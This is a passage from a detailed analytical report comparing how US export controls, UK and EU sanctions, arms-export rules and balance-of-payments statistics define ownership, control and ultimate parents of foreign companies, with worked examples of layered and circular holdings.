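- It holds 25 percent or more of them, and nobody else holds as much.
- It operates the foreign company under an exclusive management contract.
- Members of its own board make up a majority of the foreign company's board.
- It can appoint a majority of the directors.
- It can appoint the chief operating officer.

In one of BIS's examples, it presumes that an American company controls a foreign company because it holds 30 percent of the votes and no one else holds as many. In another, 10 percent is enough because the American company also has an exclusive management contract. BIS also presumes that three American companies with 20 percent each control a foreign company if they regularly vote together. A company can rebut the presumption with evidence that someone else is in control.

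A stake in a 50/50 joint venture is not enough here, unlike under the Affiliates Rule. BIS presumes that the American partner controls the venture only if there is a further fact, such as its right to appoint the chief operating officer.

The antiboycott definition applies only to that part of the EAR, so it does not settle what "ultimate parent" means in the headquarters test. Still, these six conditions are a reasonable starting point for a seller with a borderline customer.

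The State Department uses similar thresholds for arms exports. Companies that make or export arms must register with the department and disclose foreign ownership or control. According to the eCFR's *Foreign ownership and foreign control*, a firm is foreign-owned if one or more foreign persons own more than 50 percent of its voting securities. The department presumes foreign control when foreign persons own at least 25 percent of those securities, unless one US person controls an equal or larger percentage.

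The arms rule adds together the stakes of all foreign owners, even unrelated ones. If ten unrelated foreign funds each hold 3 percent of an American manufacturer and no US investor holds a large block, the department presumes foreign control. This presumption makes sense in a rule that mainly requires the company to explain its ownership, but it would be much harsher as grounds for refusing the company a shipment.

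### Sanctions in Britain and the European Union

British and EU financial sanctions freeze the assets of named people and companies, and of the companies they own or control. The freeze covers goods as well as money, so a British firm that sells servers to a sanctioned person's data center company could break the law.

Under the British test in *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, a sanctioned person need only meet either an ownership condition or a control condition. The ownership condition is met if the person holds, directly or indirectly, more than 50 percent of the shares, more than 50 percent of the voting rights, or the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board. The control condition has no numerical threshold and is met if it is reasonable to expect that the person could, if they chose to, have the company's affairs run as they wish "in most cases or in significant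 respects".

A holding of exactly 50 percent does not meet the British ownership condition, and Britain does not generally add together the stakes of separate sanctioned owners. HM Treasury's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) says the government may move toward the EU and the United States on both points. They set the threshold at "50% or more" and add separate owners' stakes together.

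The EU's regulation on Russia refers to assets that a sanctioned person has "owned, held or controlled". The ownership percentage comes from guidance, which also lists signs of control, such as the power to appoint most of the management or to use the company's assets as one's own. Mondaq's *UK Government Seeks Evidence On Ownership And Control In Financial Sanctions Regulations* reports that the EU test concentrates on actual, current control, while the British test also covers what the person could do. Most US sanctions have no control test, though the Treasury can sanction a controlled company by name.

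### Companies tied to foreign adversaries

Congress and several US agencies have written further tests for companies with links to China, Russia and a few other countries.

The 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban sets an ownership threshold of 20 percent. It covers a company if people or companies from an adversary country together own at least that much of it, or if the company is subject to their direction or control.

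The tax law of July 2025 denies several clean-energy tax credits to a company if one restricted foreign owner holds at least 25 percent of it, or if several together hold at least 40 percent. Having the right to appoint certain senior officers or holding at least 15 percent of the company's debt is also enough. A separate provision covers contracts that give a restricted foreign company effective control over a project.

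Two rules that took effect in 2025 use a 50 percent threshold. The Justice Department's rule on sensitive personal data covers foreign companies in which owners from countries of concern, alone or together, hold 50 percent or more. The Treasury's rule on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology applies the same threshold to equity, votes and voting power on the board, and meeting it on any one of the three is enough.

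### The 30 percent holder under each test

The last column of the table applies each test to an owner with 30 percent of the equity and 81 percent of the votes. The owner is the kind that each rule concerns, such as a listed company for the Affiliates Rule, an American company for the antiboycott rules, or a sanctioned person for the sanctions.

| Rule | Threshold | Equity or votes | Adds owners together? | Control clause? | Does it cover the 30% holder's company? |
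|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule (suspended) | 50% or more | Probably equity | Yes | No | Probably not |
| EAR antiboycott rules | More than 50%, or 25% if nobody holds as much | Votes | If they vote together | Yes | Presumed |
| US arms-export rules | More than 50% for ownership; 25% for presumed control | Votes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US foreign-investment review | None; "a majority or a dominant minority" | Votes | If they act together | Yes | Yes |
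| UK sanctions | More than 50% | Either | Not generally | Yes | Yes, by votes |
| EU sanctions | 50% or more | Equity | Yes | Yes | Yes, by control |
| TikTok law | 20% or more | "Stake" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2025 tax law | 25% for one owner, 40% for several | Ownership | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Justice Department data rule | 50% or more | Probably equity | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Treasury investment rule | 50% or more | Either, or board votes | Yes | Only for governments | Yes, by votes |

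Only the two rules that rely on ownership alone are likely to miss this owner. Neither mentions votes.

If the owner's shares instead carry one vote each, it has 30 percent of both equity and votes. The Treasury's investment rule and the British ownership condition then no longer cover the company. The antiboycott rules still presume control if nobody else holds as much. The arms rules do too, unless a US person holds an equal or larger block. The TikTok law and the tax law cover the company because their thresholds are below 30 percent. Under the British and EU control tests and the foreign-investment rules, the answer depends on who the other shareholders are and how the company actually works.

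Counting votes instead of shares accounts for dual-class stock, but a majority-vote threshold still excludes a large shareholder who may control a company because the other shareholders are all small. A lower threshold would include that shareholder, but also some investors who have no influence. For example, an investor with 26 percent of the votes has no influence if three others hold the rest and always vote against it.

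### What British courts have made of control

Courts have considered the British control condition several times since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and their rulings give a fair indication of how such a clause works.

In *Boris Mints and others v PJSC National Bank Trust and another* (2023), one claimant was a Russian bank owned almost entirely by Russia's central bank. Britain had sanctioned both President Putin and the central bank's governor. The Court of Appeal concluded that a person can control a company through political office, even without personally owning it, though this point did not decide the case. The court accepted that Putin "could be deemed to control everything in Russia" and said that the government or Parliament should change the law if it disliked that consequence.

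The government did not accept such a broad result. Simmons & Simmons' *Ownership and control of Russian entities* quotes guidance, issued soon afterwards, that Putin does not control every Russian company merely because he is president. A month after the appeal ruling, a High Court judge, David Foxton, found that Putin did not control Litasco, the Swiss subsidiary of the Russian oil company Lukoil. Foxton read the condition as concerning influence that already exists, since otherwise Putin would arguably control companies he had never heard of.

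But the regulation refers to what a person could do "if P chose to", which is difficult to square with a test of existing influence. Thompsell (2024), in *Kevin Hellard & Ors v OJSC Rossiysky Kredit Bank*, tried to reconcile the two rulings by dividing control into four kinds:

- A present legal right to control the company.
- Control in practice, where someone is already "calling the shots" without a legal right.
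- A legal means of gaining control later, such as an option to buy most of the shares.
- An ability to take control later by some other means.

Thompsell thought the last kind would be very rare. It exists only if the person's own choice would be enough, without other people's cooperation or serious penalties. Otherwise, he wrote, a billionaire would control every company he could afford to buy, and anyone with a gun would control the nearest convenience store.

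The option in a VIE contract could be an example of the third kind, depending on whether the law allows the subsidiary to exercise it. The power of attorney would probably already give the subsidiary control.

The background to Thompsell's ruling shows how a vague test can leave people unsure what they are allowed to do. The trustees of a bankrupt Russian banker in London did not know whether they could let four collapsed Russian banks, which accounted for just over half of £741 million in claims, vote as creditors. The trustees had established, as far as they could, that no sanctioned person owned the banks, but they could not rule out control. They risked criminal liability and a fine if they wrongly let the banks take part, and the banks could sue if wrongly excluded.

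The trustees brought in the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the Treasury office that enforces the sanctions, but it declined to give an opinion, citing limited resources. According to Conventus Law, the court eventually told the trustees to treat the banks as not sanctioned unless new evidence appeared. Others with the same problem can't count on getting a court's directions before a deal closes.

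A case under the EU test had a different result. Two companies in the EuroChem fertilizer group sued Société Générale and ING for payment under bonds worth more than €280 million. The group's founder, Andrey Melnichenko, was under EU sanctions, but a trust held his interest. Bright (2025), in *LLC Eurochem North-West-2 & Anor v Societe Generale SA & Ors*, ruled for the banks. According to Serle Court's *LLC EuroChem North-West-2 and anr v Société Générale S.A. and ors*, the judge found that Melnichenko owned and controlled the first claimant.

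Fountain Court (2025) explains that the judge treated the beneficiary of a discretionary trust, in which trustees decide who receives what, as the owner of its assets. The judge also found that Melnichenko had kept too much control for it to be a true discretionary trust. The share register would not have shown this ownership or control. The companies appealed, and Herbert Smith Freehills' *Banking Litigation Update* (2025) expected a hearing during 2026.

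### Bright line or control test

The EuroChem case is good evidence for a control test, because someone who expects sanctions can quickly move shares to a trust or a relative and keep running the business. Owners can also avoid a fixed percentage threshold by holding slightly less. When ByteDance reorganized TikTok's American business in January 2026, it kept 19.9 percent of the new joint venture, just below the law's 20 percent threshold.

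The main argument for a bright-line ownership threshold is that firms can apply it consistently, whereas two careful firms can disagree about the same customer under a control test. OFSI's *Ownership and control* summarizes 42 responses to the British government's 2026 review of its test. Firms reported higher costs from extra research, outside lawyers and delayed decisions. The Treasury also suspects that some businesses turn away lawful customers to be safe.

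Even the Treasury swapped the definitions of the two kinds of future control when it described Thompsell's ruling. In its worked example of "hypothetical control", a sanctioned founder gives his shares to three associates but keeps an unused right to appoint and remove most of the directors. That right would appear to meet the ownership condition already, so the example doesn't show why the vaguer condition is necessary.

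Binns (2026), in *'Hypothetical Control' In UK Sanctions*, argues that this is typical. He is a solicitor who advises businesses on sanctions, so he has an interest in simpler rules, but his argument is strong. The ownership condition already covers many informal arrangements, because it treats a right as belonging to whoever controls it, even if that control rests on an unenforceable understanding. That leaves secret influence, and a company is unlikely to give a counterparty proof of it.

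The government argues that without the hypothetical part, sanctioned people could keep access to assets that they clearly have the power to direct. OFSI's *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026) points out that a person who has not used a power may still have it. That is true and supports counting unused rights, but a rule can do so without an open-ended test. The review had not led to any change by September 2026, when lawyers writing in Mondaq's *Sanctions Regimes* were still waiting for its outcome.

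The choice of test depends largely on who has to apply it. Under the antiboycott and arms rules, a company examines its own subsidiaries or shareholders, so it has the documents and can rebut an incorrect presumption. Under sanctions and the Affiliates Rule, an outsider has to examine someone else's company.

For AI chips, a bright-line test that counts votes and board rights as well as equity is probably the better design. Thompsell found the British ownership condition generally straightforward because it depends on shares, votes and board rights that people can trace in documents. The Treasury's investment rule is similar. If BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule this way, it would cover Lanhai's 81 percent of the votes and a right to appoint the whole board, and sellers would still have a numerical threshold to check.

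Sellers would also need to see private shareholders' agreements, but a chip supplier can refuse to ship until the customer produces them. This kind of rule would still miss a founder's cousin who follows the founder's unwritten instructions. BIS can draw on intelligence reports, so it is better placed than a chip seller to find such people and list their companies by name.

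## Calculating ownership through layered holding companies

Large corporate groups often put several companies between the parent and the business that buys the chips. For example, the parent might own a holding company, which owns a regional holding company, which owns part of a data center operator, and outside investors may hold shares at every level. Anyone applying a percentage test has to decide what share of the operator to attribute to the parent.

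There are two main ways to calculate ownership through layered holding companies. Under the link-by-link test, a company that meets the threshold at one step counts as fully restricted at the next. The multiplication method multiplies the ownership percentages along the chain to find the top owner's economic share, meaning the part of the bottom company's value that belongs to that owner.

The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose P and Q are unrelated Chinese companies on the Entity List. P owns 60 percent of A, A owns 55 percent of B, and B owns 30 percent of C, a data center operator in Ireland. Q owns another 20 percent of C. A, B and C are foreign companies that are not on any list. Under the link-by-link method, C is a covered affiliate because B's 30 percent and Q's 20 percent both count and add up to exactly 50 percent. Under the multiplication method, P holds 9.9 percent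 of C, and P and Q together hold 29.9 percent.

### The link-by-link test

The test works as a short procedure:

1. Start with a set containing every listed company.
2. For each foreign company outside the set, add up the stakes that members of the set hold in it directly.
3. If the total is 50 percent or more, add the company to the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Every company that the procedure adds is a covered affiliate. For P's group it takes three rounds.

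| Round | Company added | Stakes that count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | P's 60% | 60% |
| 2 | B | A's 55% | 55% |
| 3 | C | B's 30% and Q's 20% | 50% |

In the first two rounds, only Q's 20 percent counts toward C, because B is not yet in the set. Once B joins, its whole 30 percent counts, including the part that economically belongs to the outside shareholders of A and B. The procedure always ends, because the number of companies is finite and none leaves the set. The order in which a seller checks the companies does not affect the result.

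If P's entry is stricter than Q's, C's suppliers face P's terms, even though P's economic share of C is less than a tenth.

Computer scientists use a similar definition of company control. *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (2020) says an owner controls a company if the owner and the companies it already controls together hold more than 50 percent of it. In one example, a person owns 30 percent of a company directly and controls another company that owns 31 percent, for a total of 61 percent. Under this definition, P controls A and B but not C, because Q's stake does not count toward P's. The BIS test covers C only because it adds unrelated owners together and accepts exactly half.

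A seller should probably keep tracing ownership through an American company in the middle of the chain. If A were a Delaware corporation, it could not be a covered affiliate, because the Affiliates Rule applies only to foreign companies. On a strict reading of the procedure, the chain would then stop at A, and neither B nor C would be restricted. But P would still own B "indirectly", and BIS surely did not mean to let a listed company exempt its foreign subsidiaries by putting an American company above them.

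### The multiplication method

Suppose P owns 60 percent of A, A owns 55 percent of B, and B owns 30 percent of C. Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives P a 33 percent share of B (0.60 × 0.55) and a 9.9 percent share of C (0.60 × 0.55 × 0.30). If several chains lead from one owner to the same company, the owner's total share is the sum of the shares calculated along each chain.

The other 70.1 percent of C belongs to investors whom BIS has not restricted. A's outside shareholders own 6.6 percent, B's own 13.5 percent, and the holders of C's remaining shares own 50 percent.

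For a large group it is easier to use a matrix, which is a table of numbers with rules for multiplying it. Let the matrix A (which has nothing to do with the company A) hold the direct stakes, so that the entry in row i and column j is the fraction of company j that company i owns. Multiplying A by itself gives the shares held through one intermediary, multiplying by A again gives those held through two, and so on. The total is:

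A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In P's group, A² contains P's 33 percent of B and company A's 16.5 percent of C. A³ contains only P's 9.9 percent of C. All higher powers are zero because no chain has more than three links.

The formula is most useful when companies own shares in each other, because a chain of ownership can then loop forever. The sum is still finite unless some group of companies in a loop completely owns itself. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) treats such groups as absent from real ownership networks. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for measuring corporate power, traces this kind of calculation to work by Brioschi and colleagues in 1989.

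Philippine law has used multiplication to decide whether a company meets the Filipino ownership requirement in industries that limit foreign ownership. Under its "Grandfather Rule", if one company owns 60 percent of a second, and the second owns 30 percent of a third, the first is treated as owning 18 percent of the third. *De Facto Control* (2017) argues that control is not proportional to shares. If two shareholders have 50 percent each and one of them gains one percentage point, that shareholder can win every vote. The article proposes instead to identify the controlling shareholder at each level and pass control down undivided, which is close to the link-by-link test.

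### Which method the US rules use

US sanctions and export controls use the link-by-link test. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) states that a company owned 50 percent or more by blocked persons (those whose property OFAC has frozen) "is itself considered to be a blocked person", so it counts as an owner when OFAC looks at the next company down. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) reports that OFAC compares this to a light switch, which is either on or off.

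BIS wrote the same principle into § 744.11 of the EAR. As published in the Federal Register, the rule counts stakes held by listed companies and by "unlisted entities" that are already restricted because of their owners. In BIS's two-step example, the rule restricts the last company even though the listed owners' combined economic share of it is only 25 percent.

OFAC also disregards the stakes held by a company that is itself below the ownership threshold, and does not attribute them "pro rata" to the company's sanctioned owners, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons*. TURBOFAC, a sanctions research service, calls OFAC's method of calculating indirect ownership "extremely idiosyncratic". If a blocked person owns 10 percent of a company that owns 80 percent of another, multiplying the stakes gives an indirect share of 8 percent, but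 OFAC's method gives zero.

Whether BIS follows OFAC here is slightly less certain. Davis Polk notes that BIS's FAQs do not repeat this part of OFAC's guidance, but expects a similar analysis because BIS said it was adopting OFAC's rule. Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025) says without reservation that ownership passes from parent to intermediate parent to subsidiary, as it does under OFAC's guidance. This is the better reading, because if BIS had wanted exporters to add diluted shares as well, it would have needed to explain how to combine two methods that give different totals.

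The National Law Review notes that the suspension of the Affiliates Rule does not affect OFAC's rule. If P and Q were on the SDN List instead of the Entity List, the same calculation would already make C a blocked person, and Americans could not sell it anything without OFAC's permission.

### Who is C's ultimate parent?

The headquarters test needs a different calculation because it depends on which company is at the top of the ownership chain, rather than on the total stake held by restricted parties. BIS has not explained how to trace ownership up to that company.

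If a parent has to be a majority owner, C has no parent, because no one owns more than half of it. Only C's own headquarters in Ireland would then matter, and the test would not require a license for advanced chips.

If control is enough, C's ultimate parent depends on who owns the other half of C. If fifty investors hold 1 percent each, B is the largest shareholder and would probably win most votes. A controls B and P controls A, so P is C's ultimate parent unless another company controls P. The chips would need a license. But if an Irish family's holding company owns the other half and picks the board, C's ultimate parent is Irish. Even then, C would be a covered affiliate if the Affiliates Rule returned.

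Economists often use a low threshold to identify ultimate owners. Abeltino and colleagues describe a method from 1999 that moves up the chain wherever a shareholder has more than a fixed share of the votes, such as 20 percent, and stops at an owner that nobody else controls. If C's other shares are widely spread, the method leads from C through B and A to P. Q's 20 percent is just too small, but one more share would make Q a second ultimate owner of C.

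The EAR may allow a company to have more than one ultimate parent. The regulation refers to a company "whose ultimate parent" is in a restricted country, which suggests there is only one. But in its May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote of companies with "an ultimate parent company" there. In an alert for Japanese clients, Baker McKenzie (2026) discusses whether the term means a single company. The question matters most for a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese group and an American group. If both are ultimate parents, the venture needs a license for advanced chips. If there can be only one, BIS would need a method for choosing between them, and it has not published one.

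### Small economic shares that count

Suppose a listed company owns 51 percent of a second company, which owns 51 percent of a third, and so on for four links. The listed company's economic share of the last company is 0.51⁴, or about 6.8 percent. The last company is still a covered affiliate because each link meets the threshold.

This looks like a mistake for a rule about freezing property, because other people own more than 93 percent of the value, but it is much easier to defend for a rule about diversion. A shareholder with 51 percent of the votes can normally choose the board, so the listed company can control each company in the chain through the one above it. Abeltino and colleagues note that such pyramids extend an owner's influence with little capital. A test that required an economic share of 50 percent would exclude the second company, where the listed company's share is only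 26 percent, and every company below it.

The argument fails if each link is exactly 50 percent. The owner might then have an equal partner at every level and be unable to choose any of the boards. The last company is still covered, even though the owner may have no control and its economic share after four links is 6.25 percent.

C's case is also doubtful if the Irish family owns the other half. P controls B's 30 percent, but neither B nor Q can outvote the family. B and Q might force a deadlock by voting together, but they are unrelated and could well be competitors.

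### Large economic shares that don't count

The opposite mistake can happen with just one holding company. In an example from Davis Polk, a sanctioned company owns 40 percent of an operating business directly and 49 percent of a holding company that owns the other 60 percent. The sanctioned company's economic share of the business is 69.4 percent, but OFAC would not treat the business as blocked. The sanctioned company's stake in the holding company is just below the threshold, so OFAC would count only the direct 40 percent, not the holding company's 60 percent.

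If the sanctioned company buys one more percent of the holding company, the total that counts jumps from 40 percent to 100 percent, though the economic share rises by only 0.6 of a percentage point. *Economic relativity* (2025), a paper on valuing companies that own one another, describes threshold rules as simple and transparent, but lists as drawbacks that they produce such jumps and ignore minority stakes.

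Cross-holdings, in which companies own shares in each other, can hide a large economic share even from someone who checks every link. Suppose a listed company, P, owns 40 percent of both X and Y, X and Y own 40 percent of each other, and outside investors hold the remaining 20 percent of each.

Let s be P's economic share of X, which by symmetry is also its share of Y. P owns 40 percent of X directly and has a share s of the 40 percent that Y owns:

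s = 0.4 + 0.4s

So s = 0.4 / 0.6, or 66.7 percent. The matrix formula gives the same answer by adding 40 percent, 16 percent, 6.4 percent and so on around the circle. The outside investors own the other third.

Neither X nor Y is a covered affiliate. P's 40 percent is not enough to bring either one into the set, so their stakes in each other never count.

The result depends on which companies the procedure treats as restricted at the start. If X were already restricted, its 40 percent of Y would count, and Y would be restricted with a total of 80 percent. Y's stake in X would then count too, bringing X to 80 percent. The principle that restricted companies pass on their restrictions is therefore consistent with restricting both X and Y or neither. Starting with only the listed companies restricts neither, which is the more natural reading, since otherwise X and Y would be restricted only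 because of each other. BIS's guidelines for the Affiliates Rule do not mention circular holdings.

P's two-thirds share of the value does not guarantee control either. The managers of each company vote its shares in the other. If they voted together against P, P and the managers would each have 40 percent of the votes in both companies, and the outside investors would decide the outcome.

### Partnerships and funds

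Many investment funds are limited partnerships. The general partner runs the fund and often supplies only 1 or 2 percent of the money. Limited partners, such as pension funds and insurers, supply the rest and usually have little say in what the fund buys.

A test based on ownership does not count a general partner's control. Suppose a listed company's subsidiary is the general partner of a fund and contributed 2 percent of its money. The fund then buys all of a data center company. Neither the fund nor the data center company is a covered affiliate, although the subsidiary runs both. If the listed company is instead a passive limited partner that contributed half of the money, the fund is covered, and so is every foreign company in which the fund holds half or more.

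BIS has also not said whether a partner's ownership is measured by its share of the capital or its share of the profits. For example, if the general partner receives 20 percent of the profits for managing the fund, a listed limited partner that supplied 55 percent of the capital would get 55 percent of the remaining 80 percent, or 44 percent of the profits. The limited partner would then be above the threshold by capital but below it by profits. A careful seller would use the higher figure.

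The way a parent divides its investment between funds can change the result even when its economic share stays the same. Suppose P has 60 percent of one fund and 40 percent of another, and each fund owns 30 percent of an operator. Only the first fund is covered, so only its 30 percent counts, and the operator is not covered and can buy. If P had 50 percent of each fund, both funds would count and the operator would be covered at 60 percent. P's economic share of the operator is 30 percent in both cases.

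Under the headquarters test, control would point to a fund's general partner and that partner's parent, while majority ownership would point to the limited partners. A fund with a Chinese manager and mostly American pension money would therefore have a Chinese parent if the test is based on control, and probably no parent if it is based on majority ownership.

### Trusts and nominees

In a trust, the trustee legally owns the shares but must manage them for the beneficiaries. The person who set up the trust may keep some powers, such as the right to replace the trustee.

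OFAC can reach many of these arrangements because its rule applies to property. Its 2014 guidance covers "interests of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", including future and contingent ones. A sanctioned person who might later receive shares from a trust could have such an interest. BIS left this language out when it adapted the guidance for the Affiliates Rule, and BIS's guidelines do not mention trusts.

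The word "owned" could therefore refer to the trustee or the beneficiaries. If only the trustee counted, a listed businessman could take his companies outside the rule by putting them into a trust for himself. Companies that a listed trust company held for ordinary clients would also become covered affiliates. Counting the beneficiaries avoids both results, but doesn't work well for a discretionary trust, where no beneficiary has a fixed percentage. In EuroChem, a London court counted the beneficiary anyway, but it was applying EU sanctions, and its ruling does not bind BIS.

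Ownership through a nominee is simpler to calculate in principle. A nominee is the registered holder of shares that belong to someone else, and normally votes as that person instructs. If a listed company holds 30 percent of a business in its own name and 20 percent through a nominee, it owns 50 percent. The rule's reference to indirect ownership presumably covers the nominee's shares. Because liability is strict, a seller who sees only the 30 percent could break the rule without knowing it.

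ArentFox Schiff notes that the EAR's general ban on dealing in goods linked to a violation applies even when the 50 percent test is not met, if the seller has reason to know that the customer is a front for a listed company.

### State-owned groups

The Chinese central government holds its shares in about a hundred large industrial groups through an agency called SASAC. Only some of these groups are on the Entity List.

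Holland & Hart's *BIS Expands End-User Controls Through Adoption Of 50 Percent Rule* (2025) describes the Affiliates Rule as a "downward" rule, meaning that restrictions pass from a listed company to the companies it owns, but not up to its owners. If BIS lists one group owned by SASAC, the Chinese agency that holds state-owned companies, SASAC itself is not restricted, so the restrictions don't pass through SASAC to the other groups it owns.

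Suppose a listed state group owns 30 percent of a Malaysian operator and an unlisted sister group owns 40 percent. Only the 30 percent counts, although the Chinese state indirectly holds 70 percent. Multiplying the stakes through each layer also gives 30 percent if the calculation starts from the listed group and 70 percent if it starts from the state, so the result depends on whether regulators treat the state as one owner.

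BIS could list SASAC, since the Entity List can include government bodies. The restrictions would then pass down each link in the ownership chain to every foreign company in the groups that SASAC controls through large enough stakes, which would probably damage trade more than BIS could accept. However, BIS tells exporters to be careful with the parents of listed companies, because it may list those parents later.

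The headquarters test avoids most of this difficulty because the groups are headquartered in China, so their foreign subsidiaries need a license for advanced chips. The test is harder to apply when several state groups each hold a minority stake in a foreign company. Together they may hold a majority, but the state is not a "company" in the usual sense, and BIS has not said whether the state can be an ultimate parent.

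Researchers also have to decide whether to link two companies because the same state owns both. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026), a study of the lithium industry, does not link them and records state-affiliated owners separately. That makes sense for studying which refineries have stakes in which mines, but it would be riskier for export controls, because a government may be able to order one of its companies to hand equipment to another.

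The lithium study also combines the two ways of tracing ownership. It groups a parent with the subsidiaries it controls, as the link-by-link test does, but counts the group's actual percentage stake in each jointly owned mine. It does not attribute any of that stake to the parent's minority shareholders.

### How long the chains are

Ownership chains with several links are common. *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021) compared Britain's public register of company owners, which covered about 4.2 million active companies, with the subsidiaries that American companies list in filings to their securities regulator. Of the 1,007 subsidiaries that could be traced to a parent through the British register, 39 percent were held directly and 21 percent were more than three links away. In 355 other cases, the subsidiary was on the register but no chain connected it to the parent.

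The register gives shareholdings in bands, with a boundary at 50 percent. For a single owner, that boundary is almost all the link-by-link test requires, but multiplication requires exact figures. If three consecutive links are each between 50 and 75 percent, the top owner's economic share could be anywhere from 12.5 to 42 percent.

*Uncovering Offshore Financial Centers* (2017) multiplied ownership shares on a much larger scale. It used more than 71 million ownership relations worldwide and followed each chain until the economic share fell below 0.1 percent, skipping loops, which produced about 11.4 million chains. The cutoff is sensible for tracking where value flows, but a chain of eleven 51 percent links would fall below it, even though the link-by-link test would cover every company in the chain.

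### Measuring who has power in a network

*The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) examines control instead of value. It identifies 43,060 multinational companies in a 2007 database and traces shareholdings up and down from each one, producing a network of 600,508 companies and shareholders with about a million ownership ties.

In their main calculation, Vitali and colleagues gave full control of a company to any shareholder with more than 50 percent and none to the others. On this measure, 737 shareholders held 80 percent of the control over the multinationals' revenue, and a group of 147 closely connected multinationals held nearly 40 percent. About three-quarters of the companies at the core of the network were financial intermediaries, such as banks and fund managers. Vitali and colleagues acknowledge disagreement over whether such investors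 use their shares to exert control.

The results held up with two other measures of control in place of the threshold. One gave each shareholder control in proportion to its stake. The other squared the stakes first, so that a shareholder much larger than the rest got most of the control. For C, the squared measure gives B about 67 percent of the control if the other half belongs to fifty investors with 1 percent each, but only 24 percent if it belongs to the Irish family. The squared measure seems closer to how companies work than a fixed threshold or a simple percentage.

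Vitali and colleagues also found that the matrix formula can badly overstate control when companies own each other. Suppose X owns all of Y, Y owns 99 percent of X, and P owns the last 1 percent of X. The formula gives P an economic share of 100 percent in both companies. That is the right share of their value, because P is the only outside owner, but it is a poor measure of control, because Y's managers vote 99 percent of X's shares. The researchers changed the calculation to correct for such loops.

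More recent work estimates how often each shareholder would cast the deciding vote. The algorithm in *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (2026) puts a company's owners in random order, adds up their stakes and assigns control to the owner whose stake brings the total to the threshold. It repeats this many times and counts how often each owner is assigned control.

If the Irish family owns the other half of C, the three owners can be ordered in only six ways. With a threshold of 50 percent, the family is decisive in four of these orders, and B and Q in one each, so B's extra 10 percent gives it no more power than Q. Together, B and Q are decisive in only two of the six orders, but the Affiliates Rule would still restrict C.

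## How balance-of-payments statistics define subsidiaries and affiliates

Statisticians also have to decide which companies belong together when they compile a country's balance of payments, which records its residents' transactions with the rest of the world, including trade, dividends, loans and investments. A companion account shows what residents own and owe abroad on a given date. For both accounts, statisticians have defined parents and subsidiaries in far more detail than BIS has given for the "ultimate parent".

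Balance-of-payments statisticians need definitions of subsidiaries and affiliates to separate direct investment from portfolio investment. A Chinese company that buys a Malaysian data center business in order to run it is making a direct investment, while a pension fund that buys 1 percent of the shares for the dividends is making a portfolio investment. A loan from a foreign parent to its subsidiary also counts as direct investment, but the same loan from an unrelated foreign bank does not.

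The main international rules come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The IMF (2025) released the seventh edition of its balance-of-payments manual in March 2025, replacing the sixth edition of 2009. In its outline for the new edition, *Functional Categories in International Accounts*, the IMF planned to keep the definitions of control, influence and subsidiaries consistent with those in the sixth. The OECD sets out the details in its *Benchmark Definition of Foreign Direct Investment*, now in its fifth edition. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which like BIS is part of the Commerce Department, collects the data.

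### Influence at 10 percent, control above 50

According to the IMF's *Selected Issues on Direct Investment*, direct investment gives an investor control of a company in another country, or a significant degree of influence over its management. In practice, a direct investment relationship begins at 10 percent of the voting power. The Code of Federal Regulations' *U.S. direct investment abroad* (2011) uses the same threshold. It counts an investment as direct if one US person owns or controls, directly or indirectly, at least 10 percent of a foreign company's voting securities.

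The OECD's *Main concepts and definitions of foreign direct investment* names three kinds of related company:

- A subsidiary is a company in which the investor has more than 50 percent of the voting power.
- An associate is a company in which the investor has at least 10 percent and no more than 50 percent.
- Fellow enterprises have a common parent but hold less than 10 percent of each other, or nothing at all.

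Suppose a Shanghai group has 80 percent of the votes in a Singaporean company and 20 percent in an Irish one. The Singaporean company is a subsidiary, the Irish company is an associate, and the two are fellow enterprises. If the Singaporean company lends money to the Irish one, statisticians record the loan as direct investment even though neither company owns shares in the other.

These definitions count votes, so they can give very different results from a test based on equity. Lanhai, the imaginary Shanghai AI company, had only 30 percent of the equity in an Irish data center company but 81 percent of the votes, which makes the Irish company its subsidiary for statistical purposes. In the reverse example, Lanhai held half the equity but only about 9 percent of the votes. Its share of the votes was too small for any direct investment relationship, though its equity stake was large enough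 for the Affiliates Rule.

The OECD tells statisticians to apply the 10 percent threshold strictly, without considering whether the investor has seats on the board, exchanges managers with the company or lends to it on favorable terms. It acknowledges that some statisticians may object, because an investor with 10 percent may have no influence and one with less may have a lot. It still prefers a fixed threshold so that countries classify the same investment in the same way.

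The 10 percent threshold is largely a convention. Accounting standards generally use 20 percent to identify related parties, and an expert group endorsed a move to 20 percent in the IMF's *Direct Investment* (2004), but the IMF's statistics committee kept 10 percent. The OECD's reasons for keeping it are mostly practical, since a change would disrupt data collection and make new figures hard to compare with old ones. These are good reasons for a statistical agency, but they aren't evidence that influence starts at 10 percent.

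### How control and influence pass down a chain

The OECD's preferred method for tracing a group is the Framework for Direct Investment Relationships. Under this framework, control passes down a chain undiminished, so a subsidiary's subsidiary is also the investor's subsidiary, however many links there are. Influence weakens by one step at each link of 10 to 50 percent:

- A subsidiary's associate is the investor's associate.
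- An associate's subsidiary is also the investor's associate.
- An associate's associate is outside the relationship.

A chain can therefore include only one link of 10 to 50 percent. The framework also adds together the votes that an investor and its subsidiaries hold in the same company.

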